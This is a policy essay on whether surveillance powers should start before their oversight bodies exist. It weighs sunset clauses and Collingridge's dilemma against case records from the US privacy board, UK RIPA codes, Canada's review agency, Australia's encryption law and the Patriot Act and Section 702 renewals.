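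Some arithmetic helps to show how much depends on the answer. Suppose an excessive power comes up for renewal every *T* years, and each renewal has a chance *q* of cutting it back to a sensible size. The excess then lasts *T*/*q* years on average. Suppose the same excess in a permanent law would last *L* years on average, and that *p* is the chance that the excessive law would have passed without a date. Otherwise legislators would have passed a sensible one. The date reduces the expected years of excess only if

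*T*/*q* < *p* × *L*

In an invented example, a law comes up for renewal every four years, each renewal has a one-in-four chance (*q*) of correcting its excess, and a permanent version would take 40 years to fix. With an expiry date, the excess lasts 16 years on average, so the date helps if *p*, the chance that the law would have passed anyway, is above 0.4. If *q* is one in ten, the excess lasts 40 years on average and the date cannot help, whatever the value of *p*. Lauenroth and Berman are arguing mostly about *p*, which nobody can observe directly. The record of renewals gives some evidence about *q*, and if *q* is very low, the dispute about cause matters much less.

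### Collingridge's dilemma

If legislators rarely fix a law when they vote on it again, they have most of their leverage before the first vote. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge gave a more general reason to act early. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, he added, change has become expensive and slow.

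*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a young technology is still changing and that its effects become visible only when people use it widely. By then people and institutions have adjusted to it and will defend it. The benefits usually reach identifiable users at once, while the harms arrive later and fall on many people. An agency with a surveillance power trains staff, builds databases and comes to rely on the results, so a limit that would have caused little difficulty at the start now disrupts investigations.

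This supports building oversight first. Legislators can easily require logs and a right of inspection while engineers are still designing a system. An overseer present from the first day also gathers the knowledge whose absence creates the dilemma.

The other half of the dilemma is also a problem for this view, because if nobody can foresee the effects, nobody knows what the overseer should check. The FISA court oversaw Section 215 from the start, but neither the court's modest test nor the counts of orders sent to Congress were designed for an order covering a large share of the country's phone records. The court's involvement may even have made matters worse, because supporters of the power, including Stimson and McNeill, cited it as a reason not to worry.

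How serious this is depends on the technology. The UCLA article notes that new technologies often carry old risks, because innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". By the same reasoning, face-matching software is new, but officers using it to search for their neighbours is an old risk that an overseer can check for from the first day. The article attributes the good safety records of nuclear power and civil aviation partly to the small number of competent organisations that run them and can build in redundant protections. National surveillance agencies are at least few in number. The article suggests that the hardest cases are diffuse and weakly defined technologies, and those whose risks depend on how people respond to them. Much of AI fits this description.

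Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, including keeping options open, managing entrenchment and choosing technologies whose errors people can correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. The remedies suggest giving an overseer a broad right to inspect rather than a fixed checklist. An inspector who starts with the wrong questions can then ask better ones, which would be impossible with authority only to count warrants.

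### No power without a working overseer

The proposal is that no power should start until its overseer has been appointed and has the staff, money and access it needs to act.

If an agency cannot use a power until its overseer is in place, the power is never used without oversight. Appointments may still run late, but the delay then affects the agency that wants the power instead of the people it watches. This gives ministers a reason to hurry, and at present they have little. When the British government rushed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act through Parliament in July 2014, it promised a Privacy and Civil Liberties Board as one of its concessions. It then dropped the board, according to Open Rights Group's *Dropping Privacy and Civil Liberties Board highlights need for judicial authorisation*. If the Act's powers had depended on the board, the government could not have dropped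 it without giving them up.

Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, had thought the board too weak anyway. It wanted judges to approve surveillance decisions in advance, "not limited reviews after the event". The case for prior approval is strongest when surveillance is secret, because people who do not know about it cannot complain, and a later reviewer may examine only a sample of cases. An official who has to persuade a judge must also write down the reasons for a search before knowing what it will find.

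Prior approval has its own weaknesses. A judge typically sees one application at a time and hears only the government's side, which is roughly what went wrong with Section 215. It can also be slow. Civil liberties groups wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for Americans' communications, but the government said this would dangerously disrupt its work, and in 2024 Congress settled for approval by a supervisor or lawyer. Judges are well placed to reject a weak case, and inspectors to notice a pattern across thousands of cases, so to some extent a system can use both. If software screens every traveller at a border, there is no single suspect for a judge to consider, and the nearest equivalent is to test and approve the system before anyone uses it.

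The most serious objection to the proposal is that anyone who can delay the overseer can also delay the power. A new power that depended on the American privacy board would have waited five years for the Senate to confirm members, and any group of senators able to stall the nominations could have blocked the power without winning a vote. Legislators could avoid this by giving oversight of the power to an existing body, whose methods might not suit it, or by allowing an exception for emergencies, which would give governments a strong incentive to declare them.

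### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, but a good deal of it is about facts:

- Do promised safeguards arrive? Starting early is easier to defend if overseers turn up within months and with real access. Those who want oversight first expect them to come late or not at all, because the government already has what it wanted.
- Do expiry dates force legislators to reconsider? Lauenroth expects them to produce disclosures and amendments, and Berman expects extensions that leave the power largely as it was.
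- Do reviews change the law? By 2016 Australia's Parliament had adopted one of Walker's six proposals to constrain ASIO's questioning power. If other legislatures respond in the same way, an overseer who arrives late can describe a fault but seldom get it fixed.
- What does a lapse cost? If investigators lose little when a power stops, they would probably have lost little by waiting for its overseer.
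- Is AI a like case? An agency usually needs a new law before it can intercept calls, and legislators can attach conditions to that law. Companies can often release an AI system without asking anyone's permission, and may alter it after the tests, so it is less clear who would hold the power back, or when.

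## Do promised safeguards arrive?

Most of the safeguards in this section did arrive, but several took years. One British watchdog was never set up, and an American one lost most of its members after more than a decade of work. The section covers cases that are well documented, often because of a scandal, a lawsuit or a campaign, so they can't show how often safeguards arrive for surveillance laws in general. Safeguards that arrived on time without controversy are less likely to be well documented. Where the date a power was first used is unknown, the section uses the date it came into force.

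### A watchdog for American counterterrorism

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks published its report on 22 July 2004, almost three years after the Patriot Act passed. It wanted the executive to prove that each power it kept was useful and adequately supervised, and it recommended a board to oversee the protection of civil liberties. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Hatch, 2012) traces what happened to the proposed board.

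President Bush responded just over five weeks later by creating a board. The Deputy Attorney General chaired it, and its twenty members were mostly senior lawyers from the departments and agencies it would examine, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. Congress wanted a more independent board, but its two chambers disagreed. The Senate passed a bill for a board whose five members would all need Senate approval, and the House passed a bill with no board.

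The compromise, which Bush signed on 17 December 2004, created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board inside the Executive Office of the President. The president could dismiss its members at will, and only two of the five needed Senate approval. The board could not compel anyone outside the government to give evidence. The intelligence director and the Attorney General could also block its requests to agencies on security grounds.

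The administration was slow to set up even this modest board. Its first budget plan contained no money for the board, and a later document included a request for $750,000, when the Department of Homeland Security's civil liberties office was due to receive $13 million. In December 2005 the former members of the September 11 commission complained that "no meetings have been held, no staff named". The board first met on 14 March 2006, almost four and a half years after the Patriot Act became law.

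The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did not last long in its original form. Administration officials heavily edited its first report to Congress. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned in May 2007 because he thought his colleagues had accepted the changes too readily and read their duties too narrowly. Congress then rebuilt the board as an independent agency. A law signed on 3 August 2007 required Senate approval for all five members, gave them six-year terms and allowed no more than three from the same party.

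The old members' terms ended when the new arrangement took effect on 30 January 2008, but the Senate had not confirmed any successors. Congress's attempt to replace a weak overseer with a strong one therefore left it without an overseer for four and a half years.

The board still had no members when Congress created Section 702 in July 2008 and when it extended the remaining temporary Patriot Act powers in May 2011. Other overseers were working, but the body Congress had set up to advise on privacy could not advise on either decision.

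Both the White House and the Senate contributed to the delay. The Senate confirmed none of President Bush's 2008 nominees. President Obama made his first two nominations on 5 January 2011, almost two years after taking office, and two members were too few for the quorum of three. He nominated three more that December, and the Senate confirmed four of the five on 2 August 2012. The fifth, the chairman David Medine, who held the only full-time seat, was not confirmed until May 2013. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Confirms Chair of Privacy & Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2013) records a vote of 53 to 45, after Senator Charles Grassley objected that Medine would not give a plain yes when asked whether the country was engaged in a war on terrorism.

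Snowden's leaks began a month later, and in January 2014 the board reported on the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215. A majority concluded that the programme was unlawful and should end, while two members dissented on the law. Congress ended the programme the following year, and British campaigners used the board's findings to question whether bulk collection was useful in their own country.

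This is good evidence that even a very late overseer can help to change a law. It is less encouraging about programmes that stay secret, because the government had been collecting the records under court orders since 2006 and the board published its conclusions only after a leak had made the collection public.

### How the board lost its members

Even before the recent dismissals, vacancies left the board without a quorum from early 2017 until the Senate confirmed new members in October 2018. In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board adopted a policy for the next time it lacked one. That policy, PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024), updated three earlier memoranda and delegated authority for some of the board's work.

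The board soon needed the policy, because in January 2025 President Trump dismissed three Democrats, Travis LeBlanc, Edward Felten and Sharon Bradford Franklin. That left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member of the five-seat board. LeBlanc and Felten sued. Members of the original board had served at the president's pleasure. The legal difficulty arose in 2007, when Congress introduced six-year terms but did not say whether a president could still remove someone before the term ended.

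Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Reinstating the two men would have restored the board's quorum. Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order while the government appealed.

In October the appeals court put the case on hold. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports that the judges were waiting for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute about the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The president won that case in 2026. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* describes the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies,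 and reports that the next day the justices refused to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of another board.

The ruling makes it much harder for the privacy board's members to win. Their case was still open in mid-November 2026, when James published an article urging the court to protect the board's independence. Four days later, Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that an appeals panel in Washington had considered the administration's bid to remove members of two government boards. Delay also helps the government, because members can stay for only up to a year after their six-year terms expire, and a slow case can outlast a member's time in the seat.

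The board has kept publishing reports. In April 2026, weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, it issued a staff report that largely supported the power, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The staff found that the power still produced valuable intelligence and that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also worried that the FBI might now be searching the data for Americans' communications too rarely. Such searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

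Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "a BethCLOB report". The board replied that its staff were working under rules a full quorum had adopted before the dismissals. Both points are fair. The staff may well be right about the value of Section 702, and their concern about missed threats deserves an answer, but another reader could conclude from the same fall in searches that the 2024 safeguards were working. Members who disagreed with the majority in 2014 could publish their reasons, but in 2026 nobody was left on the board to write a dissent.

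### The British board that never met

On 10 July 2014 the British government announced a Privacy and Civil Liberties Board while rushing an emergency law on communications data through Parliament. The law received Royal Assent a week later. Open Rights Group's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Board* says people believed the board was a concession to the Liberal Democrats, the junior partner in the coalition government. That autumn their leader, Nick Clegg, said he expected the board to be in place before the next election, due in May 2015.

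The original plan, set out in the UK government's terms of reference, *Independent Privacy and Civil Liberties Board*, was for the board to advise ministers on new policies and legislation, carry out inquiries and send the Prime Minister an annual report to put before Parliament. The board was to replace the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a part-time post then held by the barrister David Anderson, who reported on how the main anti-terrorism laws were working.

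By the end of the year ministers had scaled this down. The Home Office's *Consultation on establishing a UK Privacy and Civil Liberties Board* (2014) proposed a body to support the Reviewer, who would chair it. This was partly a retreat, but it also followed the Reviewer's own advice. In July 2014 Anderson had argued for keeping a single part-time reviewer with more help, though he accepted that a properly constituted board could bring advantages.

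Parliament then allowed ministers to create the board but did not require them to. Under section 46 of the *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015*, the Secretary of State "may by regulations" establish a body to advise and assist the Reviewer. Both Houses would have to approve the first set of regulations, which would settle the body's membership, staff and procedures.

The government never made the regulations. After the May 2015 election the Conservatives governed without the Liberal Democrats, and in September Anderson reported being told there were "no current plans" for a board. The government instead invited him to discuss how he could get help "at much more modest expense".

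Cost is therefore the reason on record. The Home Office's *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015* (2015), an impact assessment, put the likely bill at about £0.6 million a year for three to five part-time members and a small secretariat. The Reviewer's existing budget was £250,000, so the board would have more than tripled the cost of this oversight, but the sum was tiny for a national government. The departure of the party that wanted the board seems likely to have mattered at least as much, although that is an inference from the timing.

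The promised new overseer was never set up, but the 2015 Act did strengthen the existing one. It let the Reviewer examine several anti-terrorism laws that had been outside his remit and set his own annual programme instead of covering the same statutes every year. Anderson had complained about both restrictions.

Section 46 has been in force since 12 April 2015, according to the official text as updated to 30 May 2026. Legislators have deleted a cross-reference from it but have not repealed the power to create the board. The board still does not exist, and a Home Secretary could set it up without a new Act.

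### RIPA's codes of practice

Britain did better with RIPA, the 2000 Act that brought together most of its surveillance powers. An interception commissioner was already in place when the powers began, so the gaps concern the rules officials were supposed to follow. The Act's codes of practice set out who should approve an operation, what they have to consider and which records they must keep.

Ministers brought RIPA's provisions on covert surveillance and informants into force on 25 September 2000, and those on interception on 2 October. The approved code for interception followed on 1 July 2002, and the codes for covert surveillance and informants on 1 August. Officials had therefore used the powers for nearly two years before the approved codes arrived.

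The power to demand communications data and the code governing it both took longer to arrive. Communications data shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of the message. In June 2002, after a public outcry, the Home Office withdrew a plan to let many more public bodies demand this data, and the power did not begin until 5 January 2004. Its code came into force more than three and a half years later, on 1 October 2007. Until then, officials worked from a draft that Parliament had not approved.

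Part III of the Act, on encrypted data, had no such gap because the Home Office held it back until its code of practice was ready. Investigators therefore waited more than seven years for a power that Parliament had already granted, and may have lost some evidence. But a government that thought the power was urgent would probably not have waited so long, and encryption was less common in 2000 than it later became.

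### Magistrates and councils

Local councils could use RIPA for covert surveillance, and some used it for matters unrelated to terrorism. In 2008, Poole council officials secretly followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which RIPA had set up to hear complaints, ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful.

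The coalition government promised in May 2010 that councils would need a magistrate's approval to use their surveillance power. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 made this a legal requirement, which took effect on 1 November 2012, twelve years after the power began.

RIPA's drafters had not promised this safeguard. It took twelve years for misuse to become visible, politicians to object and Parliament to act, and ministers had been committed to the safeguard for only the last two and a half of those years.

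The Poole case also shows that the Tribunal worked as designed, but only for people who knew they had been watched. The family could complain because the council had told them about the surveillance, which an intelligence agency would not usually do. The Tribunal ruled on their complaint ten years after the law began and two years after the surveillance.

### Bulk data under a law from 1984

The longest gap concerns a power that few people knew the government was using. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, which was broadly worded, let a minister give telephone companies secret directions in the interests of national security. The minister could keep a direction from Parliament if publishing it would harm national security. From about 1998 the government used these directions to obtain communications data in bulk, covering large numbers of people not suspected of anything.

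RIPA passed two years later, with its own rules for communications data, a commissioner and a Tribunal, but the bulk collection continued under the older Act. A legislator reading RIPA in 2000 could reasonably have thought it covered this kind of surveillance, because one of its stated purposes was to regulate access to communications data.

In 2015 the government formally made the interception commissioner responsible for examining section 94 directions, but did not put the arrangement in statute. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, acknowledged the bulk collection in the House of Commons on 4 November 2015, when she published a draft of what became the Investigatory Powers Act. The commissioner's office published a review of the directions in July 2016. In October 2016 the Tribunal ruled that the collection had breached the right to privacy until the government acknowledged it.

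The collection had therefore run for about seventeen years before the public knew of any overseer. Any private checks in those years could have caught some mistakes, but they could not have reassured people who did not know about the collection, or helped them complain. Nobody had promised a safeguard, because the government would first have had to admit that there was something to oversee, so a count of broken promises would miss this case.

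### Canada's late but broader reviewer

Canada's Anti-terrorism Act received Royal Assent on 18 June 2015. It allowed the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, the domestic spy agency, to disrupt threats as well as collect information about them, and let government bodies share information about national security more easily.

Canada's spy agency already had a review committee, which Parliament had created in 1984. During the debate, Privacy Commissioner Daniel Therrien warned that fourteen of the seventeen bodies that could now receive shared information had no dedicated independent review. The committee could examine the spy agency's files, but it could not track information once it had passed to another department.

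The Liberal Party criticised this arrangement and won the election that October. On 20 June 2017 its government introduced a bill to create the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, with authority to examine national security work across government. The bill became law in June 2019, and the agency was established on 12 July, about four years after the powers that partly prompted it.

Of all the safeguards here, this one expanded the most between promise and arrival. The agency took over the old committee's work and could follow a case from one department to another, which none of the earlier reviewers could do. A separate committee of parliamentarians had started in 2017. Supporters of early authorisation could reasonably cite Canada, because experience with the first law helped legislators see where review was missing. But Therrien had pointed out the same gap before the law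 passed, so legislators did not need the four years to discover it.

### Australia's promise to reconsider

In December 2018 Australia's government wanted a law that would let police and intelligence agencies get help from technology companies with encrypted communications. Some help would be voluntary, but the law would also allow compulsory notices, including ones that required a company to build a new capability. Companies objected that this could weaken their products' security for everyone.

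The opposition Labor Party had prepared amendments. On 6 December, the last sitting day of the year, it dropped them and let the bill pass, on the understanding that the government would consider changes in the new year. Labor said it did not want to leave the security agencies without the powers over Christmas. This was close to the trade Berman describes, except that the doubtful legislators accepted a promise of later amendments instead of an expiry date.

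Parliament had not passed those changes by the election of May 2019. In mid-2020 James Renwick, who followed Walker and Gyles as monitor, recommended that members of an independent tribunal approve the compulsory notices. At that point, eighteen months after the bargain, agency heads and the Attorney-General could still issue them without independent approval.

The promise was weak because the government could keep it by considering amendments without making any. Labor also gave up its best opportunity to secure changes, because the government needed the bill passed that day and needed very little from Labor afterwards.

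### The dates side by side

The table gives the four dates for each safeguard and the oversight gap in years. For the American board, the starting point is the Patriot Act, whose use the board was partly meant to check.

| Safeguard | Power began | Promised | Due | Arrived | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US privacy board, first version | 26 Oct 2001 | 17 Dec 2004 | No date | 14 Mar 2006 | 4.4 |
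| US privacy board, independent | 26 Oct 2001 | 3 Aug 2007 | 30 Jan 2008 | 2 Aug 2012 | 10.8 |
| UK privacy board | 17 July 2014 | 10 July 2014 | May 2015 | Never | No end |
| RIPA interception code | 2 Oct 2000 | 28 July 2000 | No date | 1 July 2002 | 1.7 |
| RIPA covert surveillance code | 25 Sept 2000 | 28 July 2000 | No date | 1 Aug 2002 | 1.8 |
| RIPA communications data code | 5 Jan 2004 | 28 July 2000 | No date | 1 Oct 2007 | 3.7 |
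| RIPA encryption code | 1 Oct 2007 | 28 July 2000 | No date | 1 Oct 2007 | 0 |
| Magistrates' approval for councils | 25 Sept 2000 | May 2010 | No date | 1 Nov 2012 | 12.1 |
| Public overseer for section 94 data | About 1998 | No promise | No date | 2015 | About 17 |
| Canada's review agency | 18 June 2015 | 20 June 2017 | No date | 12 July 2019 | 4.1 |
| Australia's encryption law amendments | Dec 2018 | 6 Dec 2018 | Early 2019 | Not by mid-2020 | At least 1.6 |

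Only one of the eleven safeguards arrived within a year of the power starting, because the Home Office delayed the power. Five arrived between one and five years after the power began, and three took more than ten years. Other overseers usually provided some checks in the meantime.

Only three of the safeguards had even a rough target date, and all three missed it. The American board was four and a half years late, the British board never appeared, and Australia's amendments had still not arrived more than a year after they were due for discussion. Governments never said when most of the others would be ready, so those could not be called late.

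The wording of the law seems to have mattered too. RIPA required ministers to issue codes, and they eventually did. Section 46 allowed a minister to create a board, and no minister has. The American law of 2007 required the president and the Senate to fill the new board, but each could wait for the other, and it took them one day less than five years. Safeguards that are required without a deadline appear to arrive late, and those that are only permitted may not arrive at all, though a handful of cases cannot prove this.

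Much of the time in the longest gaps also passed before anyone had promised a safeguard. The independent American board arrived after 10.8 years, 5.8 of them before Congress legislated for it and 5 afterwards. For magistrates' approval, about 9.6 years passed before legislation and 2.5 after. A rule that no power may start until its promised safeguards are ready would have prevented the gaps in RIPA's codes and stopped the 2014 emergency law from operating without its board. It would not have prevented the gaps for section 94 or the councils, where legislators had not yet seen that a safeguard was missing.

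Some safeguards fell short for reasons other than delay. The first American board had so little independence that Congress replaced it after less than two years of meetings. The British board became weaker between July and December 2014 and then disappeared. Canada's agency was late but had a wider remit than the bodies before it. Magistrates' approval was also an improvement, because councils had previously approved their own surveillance.

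The independent American board is the hardest case to classify. It took almost eleven years to arrive, and its 2014 report helped end a major programme. But for the fourteen months to April 2026 it had too few members to act as a board, except for a few weeks in 2025 when a court order restored two of them on paper. Congress had given members fixed terms to protect them from dismissal, but the law did not explicitly bar the president from dismissing them.

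## Do expiry dates make legislatures reconsider?

An expiry date obliges legislators to vote on a power again, even if the promised watchdog is years late. Congress has faced enough of these deadlines since 2001 to show what usually happens. The Patriot Act's temporary powers reached ten between 2005 and 2020, and Section 702 had reached five by April 2024.

### The Patriot Act's ten deadlines

Sixteen temporary sections of the Patriot Act were due to expire on 31 December 2005, along with a power to watch foreign terrorists acting alone, which Congress had added in 2004. The House voted first, on 21 July 2005, two weeks after the London bombings, which Heritage Foundation analysts were citing as a reason to renew without delay. According to JURIST's *PATRIOT Games* (2006), the House bill removed the expiry dates from almost all the controversial sections and made only small amendments.

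The Senate was harder to persuade. On 16 December the *New York Times* revealed that President Bush had let the National Security Agency (NSA) spy on people inside the United States without the court orders that FISA required. The same day, supporters of a compromise bill won only 52 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate. Senators then agreed to a six-month extension, which the House cut to five weeks.

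| Deadline | House | Senate | Length of renewal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Dec 2005 | No recorded vote | No recorded vote | 5 weeks | Clean extension |
| 3 Feb 2006 | No recorded vote | 95–1 | 5 weeks | Clean extension |
| 10 Mar 2006 | 251–174 | 89–10 | Nearly 4 years for three powers | Fourteen sections permanent, new safeguards on the rest |
| 31 Dec 2009 | 395–34 | 88–10 | 2 months | Clean extension, in a defence spending bill |
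| 28 Feb 2010 | 315–97 | No recorded vote | 1 year | Clean extension |
| 28 Feb 2011 | 279–143 | 86–12 | 3 months | Clean extension |
| 27 May 2011 | 250–153 | 72–23 | 4 years | Clean extension |
| 1 June 2015 | 338–88 | 67–32 | 4½ years | One-day lapse, then renewal with new safeguards |
| 15 Dec 2019 | 231–192 | 74–20 | 3 months | Clean extension, in a budget bill |
| 15 Mar 2020 | None in time | None in time | None | Lapse |

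Most of the dates come from Liu's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (2021), written for the Congressional Research Service.

The March 2006 law was Congress's first real decision on the provisions. It made fourteen of the seventeen permanent, including the right to sue in section 223, and kept expiry dates only on roving wiretaps, Section 215 (business records) and the power over lone terrorists. Lungren (2012), in *A Congressional Perspective on the Patriot Act Extenders*, recalls working for this split as a Republican member of the House because he thought roving wiretaps and business records called for more caution.

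The doubters did win some changes. The FBI now had to give the court facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records it wanted were relevant to an authorised investigation, instead of merely asserting that they were. The law also added a requirement that one of three senior FBI officials approve requests for library and similar records. Lungren adds that senators let the bill through only after passing a separate one with three further provisions.

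The next round produced much less. Congress postponed the decision twice in 2009 and 2010, and again in February 2011 after the House vote that fell seven short of two-thirds. Both judiciary committees had drafted more considered bills. The Senate committee's bill would have ended the three powers in 2013 and put an expiry date on national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without a judge. The House committee's bill would have extended two of the powers to 2017 and made the third permanent. Congress passed neither, and in May 2011 it only moved the expiry date to June 2015.

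Scrutiny had also declined. The House Judiciary Committee reported holding eleven hearings with 35 witnesses between April and July 2005. Lungren lists one legislative hearing and one classified briefing for 2009 and 2010 combined, and three hearings in the spring of 2011. He blames the earlier Congress for acting too slowly, though he also argues that a coming deadline encourages oversight.

Of the ten deadlines, seven ended in clean extensions, two in renewals with new safeguards and one in a lapse that Congress did not reverse. Congress refined and reenacted the Patriot Act at only two of its expiry dates, although Human Rights First claimed that it had "refined and reenacted" both that Act and FISA at each one.

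### Section 702's five deadlines

Section 702 has never become permanent. The table starts with the vote that created it.

| Deadline | House | Senate | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New power, July 2008 | 293–129 | 69–28 | 4½ years | First enactment |
| 31 Dec 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | 5 years | Clean extension |
| 31 Dec 2017 | 231–188 | 66–32 | 19 days | Clean extension, in a budget bill |
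| 19 Jan 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | Nearly 6 years | Renewal with new safeguards |
| 31 Dec 2023 | 310–118 | 87–13 | 110 days | Clean extension, in a defence bill |
| 19 Apr 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | 2 years | Renewal with new safeguards, hours late |

Senators debated the power in December 2012. Ron Wyden proposed that the intelligence director report on how many Americans' communications the agencies had collected, and lost by 43 votes to 52. Jeff Merkley proposed that the government declassify important FISA court opinions, or at least summaries of them, and lost by 37 to 54. Under either amendment, Congress and the public would have learned more before the next expiry date.

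The later renewals changed more. In January 2018 Congress added reporting duties and the search procedures, after the NSA admitted breaking its own rules. By 2023 even the power's strongest supporters wanted changes. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) warned that the country would go "blind" to many threats without Section 702, but said that recent abuses required a complete review.

In April 2024 Congress barred political appointees from approving the FBI's searches for Americans' communications, made training compulsory and ended nearly all searches unrelated to national security. Kuersten (2025) explains in *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* that Congress also told the FBI to set minimum penalties for staff who search improperly.

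The same law widened the power by letting the government compel help from more kinds of business and use the data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. The reform that civil liberties groups most wanted, a warrant requirement for searches about Americans, failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Supporters had planned a five-year renewal but cut it to two years after nineteen Republicans blocked the bill, so the critics' gains included an earlier deadline. The new deadline was 20 April 2026 (Brookings, *A key intelligence law expires in April*, 2026), and the power lapsed that June.

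### Stopgaps and decisions

Across both laws, ten of the fifteen deadlines ended in clean extensions, four in renewals with new safeguards and one in a lasting lapse. Only three of the ten clean extensions had a recorded vote in both chambers on the surveillance powers alone. Four others were part of budget or defence bills, including the December 2009 defence budget, so a vote for the bill did not show that a member had decided anything about surveillance. The remaining three passed without a recorded vote in at least one chamber.

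Counting this way is hard on Congress, however, because seven of the ten clean extensions lasted less than four months. Most of these bought time for an argument already under way. If each run of short extensions counts together with the decision that ended it, Congress faced the question seven times:

- in 2006, 2015, 2018 and 2024 it renewed the powers with new safeguards;
- in 2011 and 2012 it renewed them for four and five years without changes;
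- in 2020 it let the remaining Patriot Act powers lapse.

By this count, an expiry date led to some change in the law five times out of seven. Both exceptions came shortly before Edward Snowden's leaks of June 2013, while the government was running a surveillance programme that most of the public, and some of the members voting, didn't know about.

### Renewing a secret programme

On 24 May 2006, about eleven weeks after Congress renewed Section 215, the FISA court secretly approved the NSA's request for telephone companies to hand over records of nearly all the calls they handled. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant to terrorism investigations because analysts needed all of it to trace a suspect's contacts. The relevance test, which Congress had just added as a safeguard, became the legal basis for collecting the records of millions of people whom nobody suspected.

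Congress did not vote on the section again until December 2009. That month the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees a classified paper describing the programme and asked them to let every member read it. In February 2010 both committees invited their colleagues to read it in a secure room. The approaching deadline had led the government to disclose information, much as Lauenroth would predict, but only to members who went there to read it, and they could not discuss it in public debate.

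In February 2011 the department sent an updated paper. The Senate committee again told senators about it, but the House committee did not pass the invitation on, although it arranged some briefings. About ninety new House members had also missed the 2010 invitation. In May they voted on a four-year extension of the law, many of them without knowing about its most important use. During the Senate debate Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He could not explain why without revealing classified information.

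In an essay written the year before the leaks, Lungren described prior court approval and vigorous oversight as essential to Congress's support for the powers. He also noted that the critics had offered his committee no evidence of abuse, but those who testified in 2011 had no way of getting it.

Officials may also cite an uninformed renewal as consent. Government lawyers later argued that Congress had approved the programme by renewing Section 215 after the FISA court had interpreted it, and a FISA judge accepted this in 2013. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the argument in May 2015, partly because Congress could hardly have endorsed an interpretation that so few people knew about.

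### What the leak did and what the date did

For the two years between Snowden's disclosures and the next deadline, members of Congress knew about the programme but did not have to act. In July 2013 the House voted 217 to 205 against an amendment to cut off its funding. In May 2014 the House passed a reform bill by 303 to 121, but in November a similar bill received only 58 of the 60 votes needed for the Senate to take it up. The programme continued throughout, although President Obama had said he wanted the government to stop holding the records.

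The leak had clearly changed opinion. In May 2011, 153 members voted against extending the law, and just over two years later 205 voted against the programme. The two votes were on different questions, but the difference is hard to explain without the disclosure. The leak also allowed the ACLU to challenge the programme in court. Judges usually dismiss challenges to secret surveillance because plaintiffs cannot prove that the government has watched them, but one of Snowden's documents was an order covering the customers of Verizon, a telephone company that the ACLU used. In May 2015 the appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. It did not order the government to stop, because Congress was about to debate the expiring law.

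The expiry date meant that the programme would lose its legal basis on 1 June 2015 if the Senate could not agree. On 23 May a reform bill, the USA FREEDOM Act, got 57 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed, and a two-month extension of the existing law got 45. If the law had been permanent, this deadlock would have let the programme continue, as deadlock had the previous November. On the evening of 31 May, 77 senators voted to take up the reform bill that the Senate had blocked eight days earlier. The programme's legal basis ran out on 1 June, and the bill became law the next day.

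The Act banned bulk collection, left the call records with the telephone companies and required the government to ask for them using specific search terms. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), it also expressly allowed the FISA court to appoint outside advisers.

First Branch Forecast's *Sunsetting the Politics of Terror*, written days after the powers expired, gives other reasons why this deadline went differently. Many members had not been in Congress in 2001, tempers had cooled, and supporters of a plain extension had lost their credibility. The first two were already partly true in 2011, when Congress extended the powers for four years. The loss of credibility was new and came largely from the leak.

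The record suggests fairly clearly that expiry dates led Congress to change Section 215 only once the public knew how it was being used. Congress faced deadlines between 2009 and 2011, before the public knew, and left the law unchanged. It came close to changing the law in 2013 and 2014, when the public knew but no deadline was due. It changed the law in 2015, when the public knew and a deadline was due. An article in Just Security, which counted seven earlier renewals of Section 215, concluded that "sunsets require sunshine". The 2014 vote was close enough that reform might eventually have passed without a deadline, but Mitch McConnell, majority leader of the new Senate in 2015, wanted to extend the law unchanged.

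Obama supported the reform, so the veto, which is central to Lauenroth's case for expiry dates, played no part. A minority of senators had blocked the reform in 2014. The expiry date weakened any minority that wanted to keep the programme, because the programme would now lapse if they blocked the bill.

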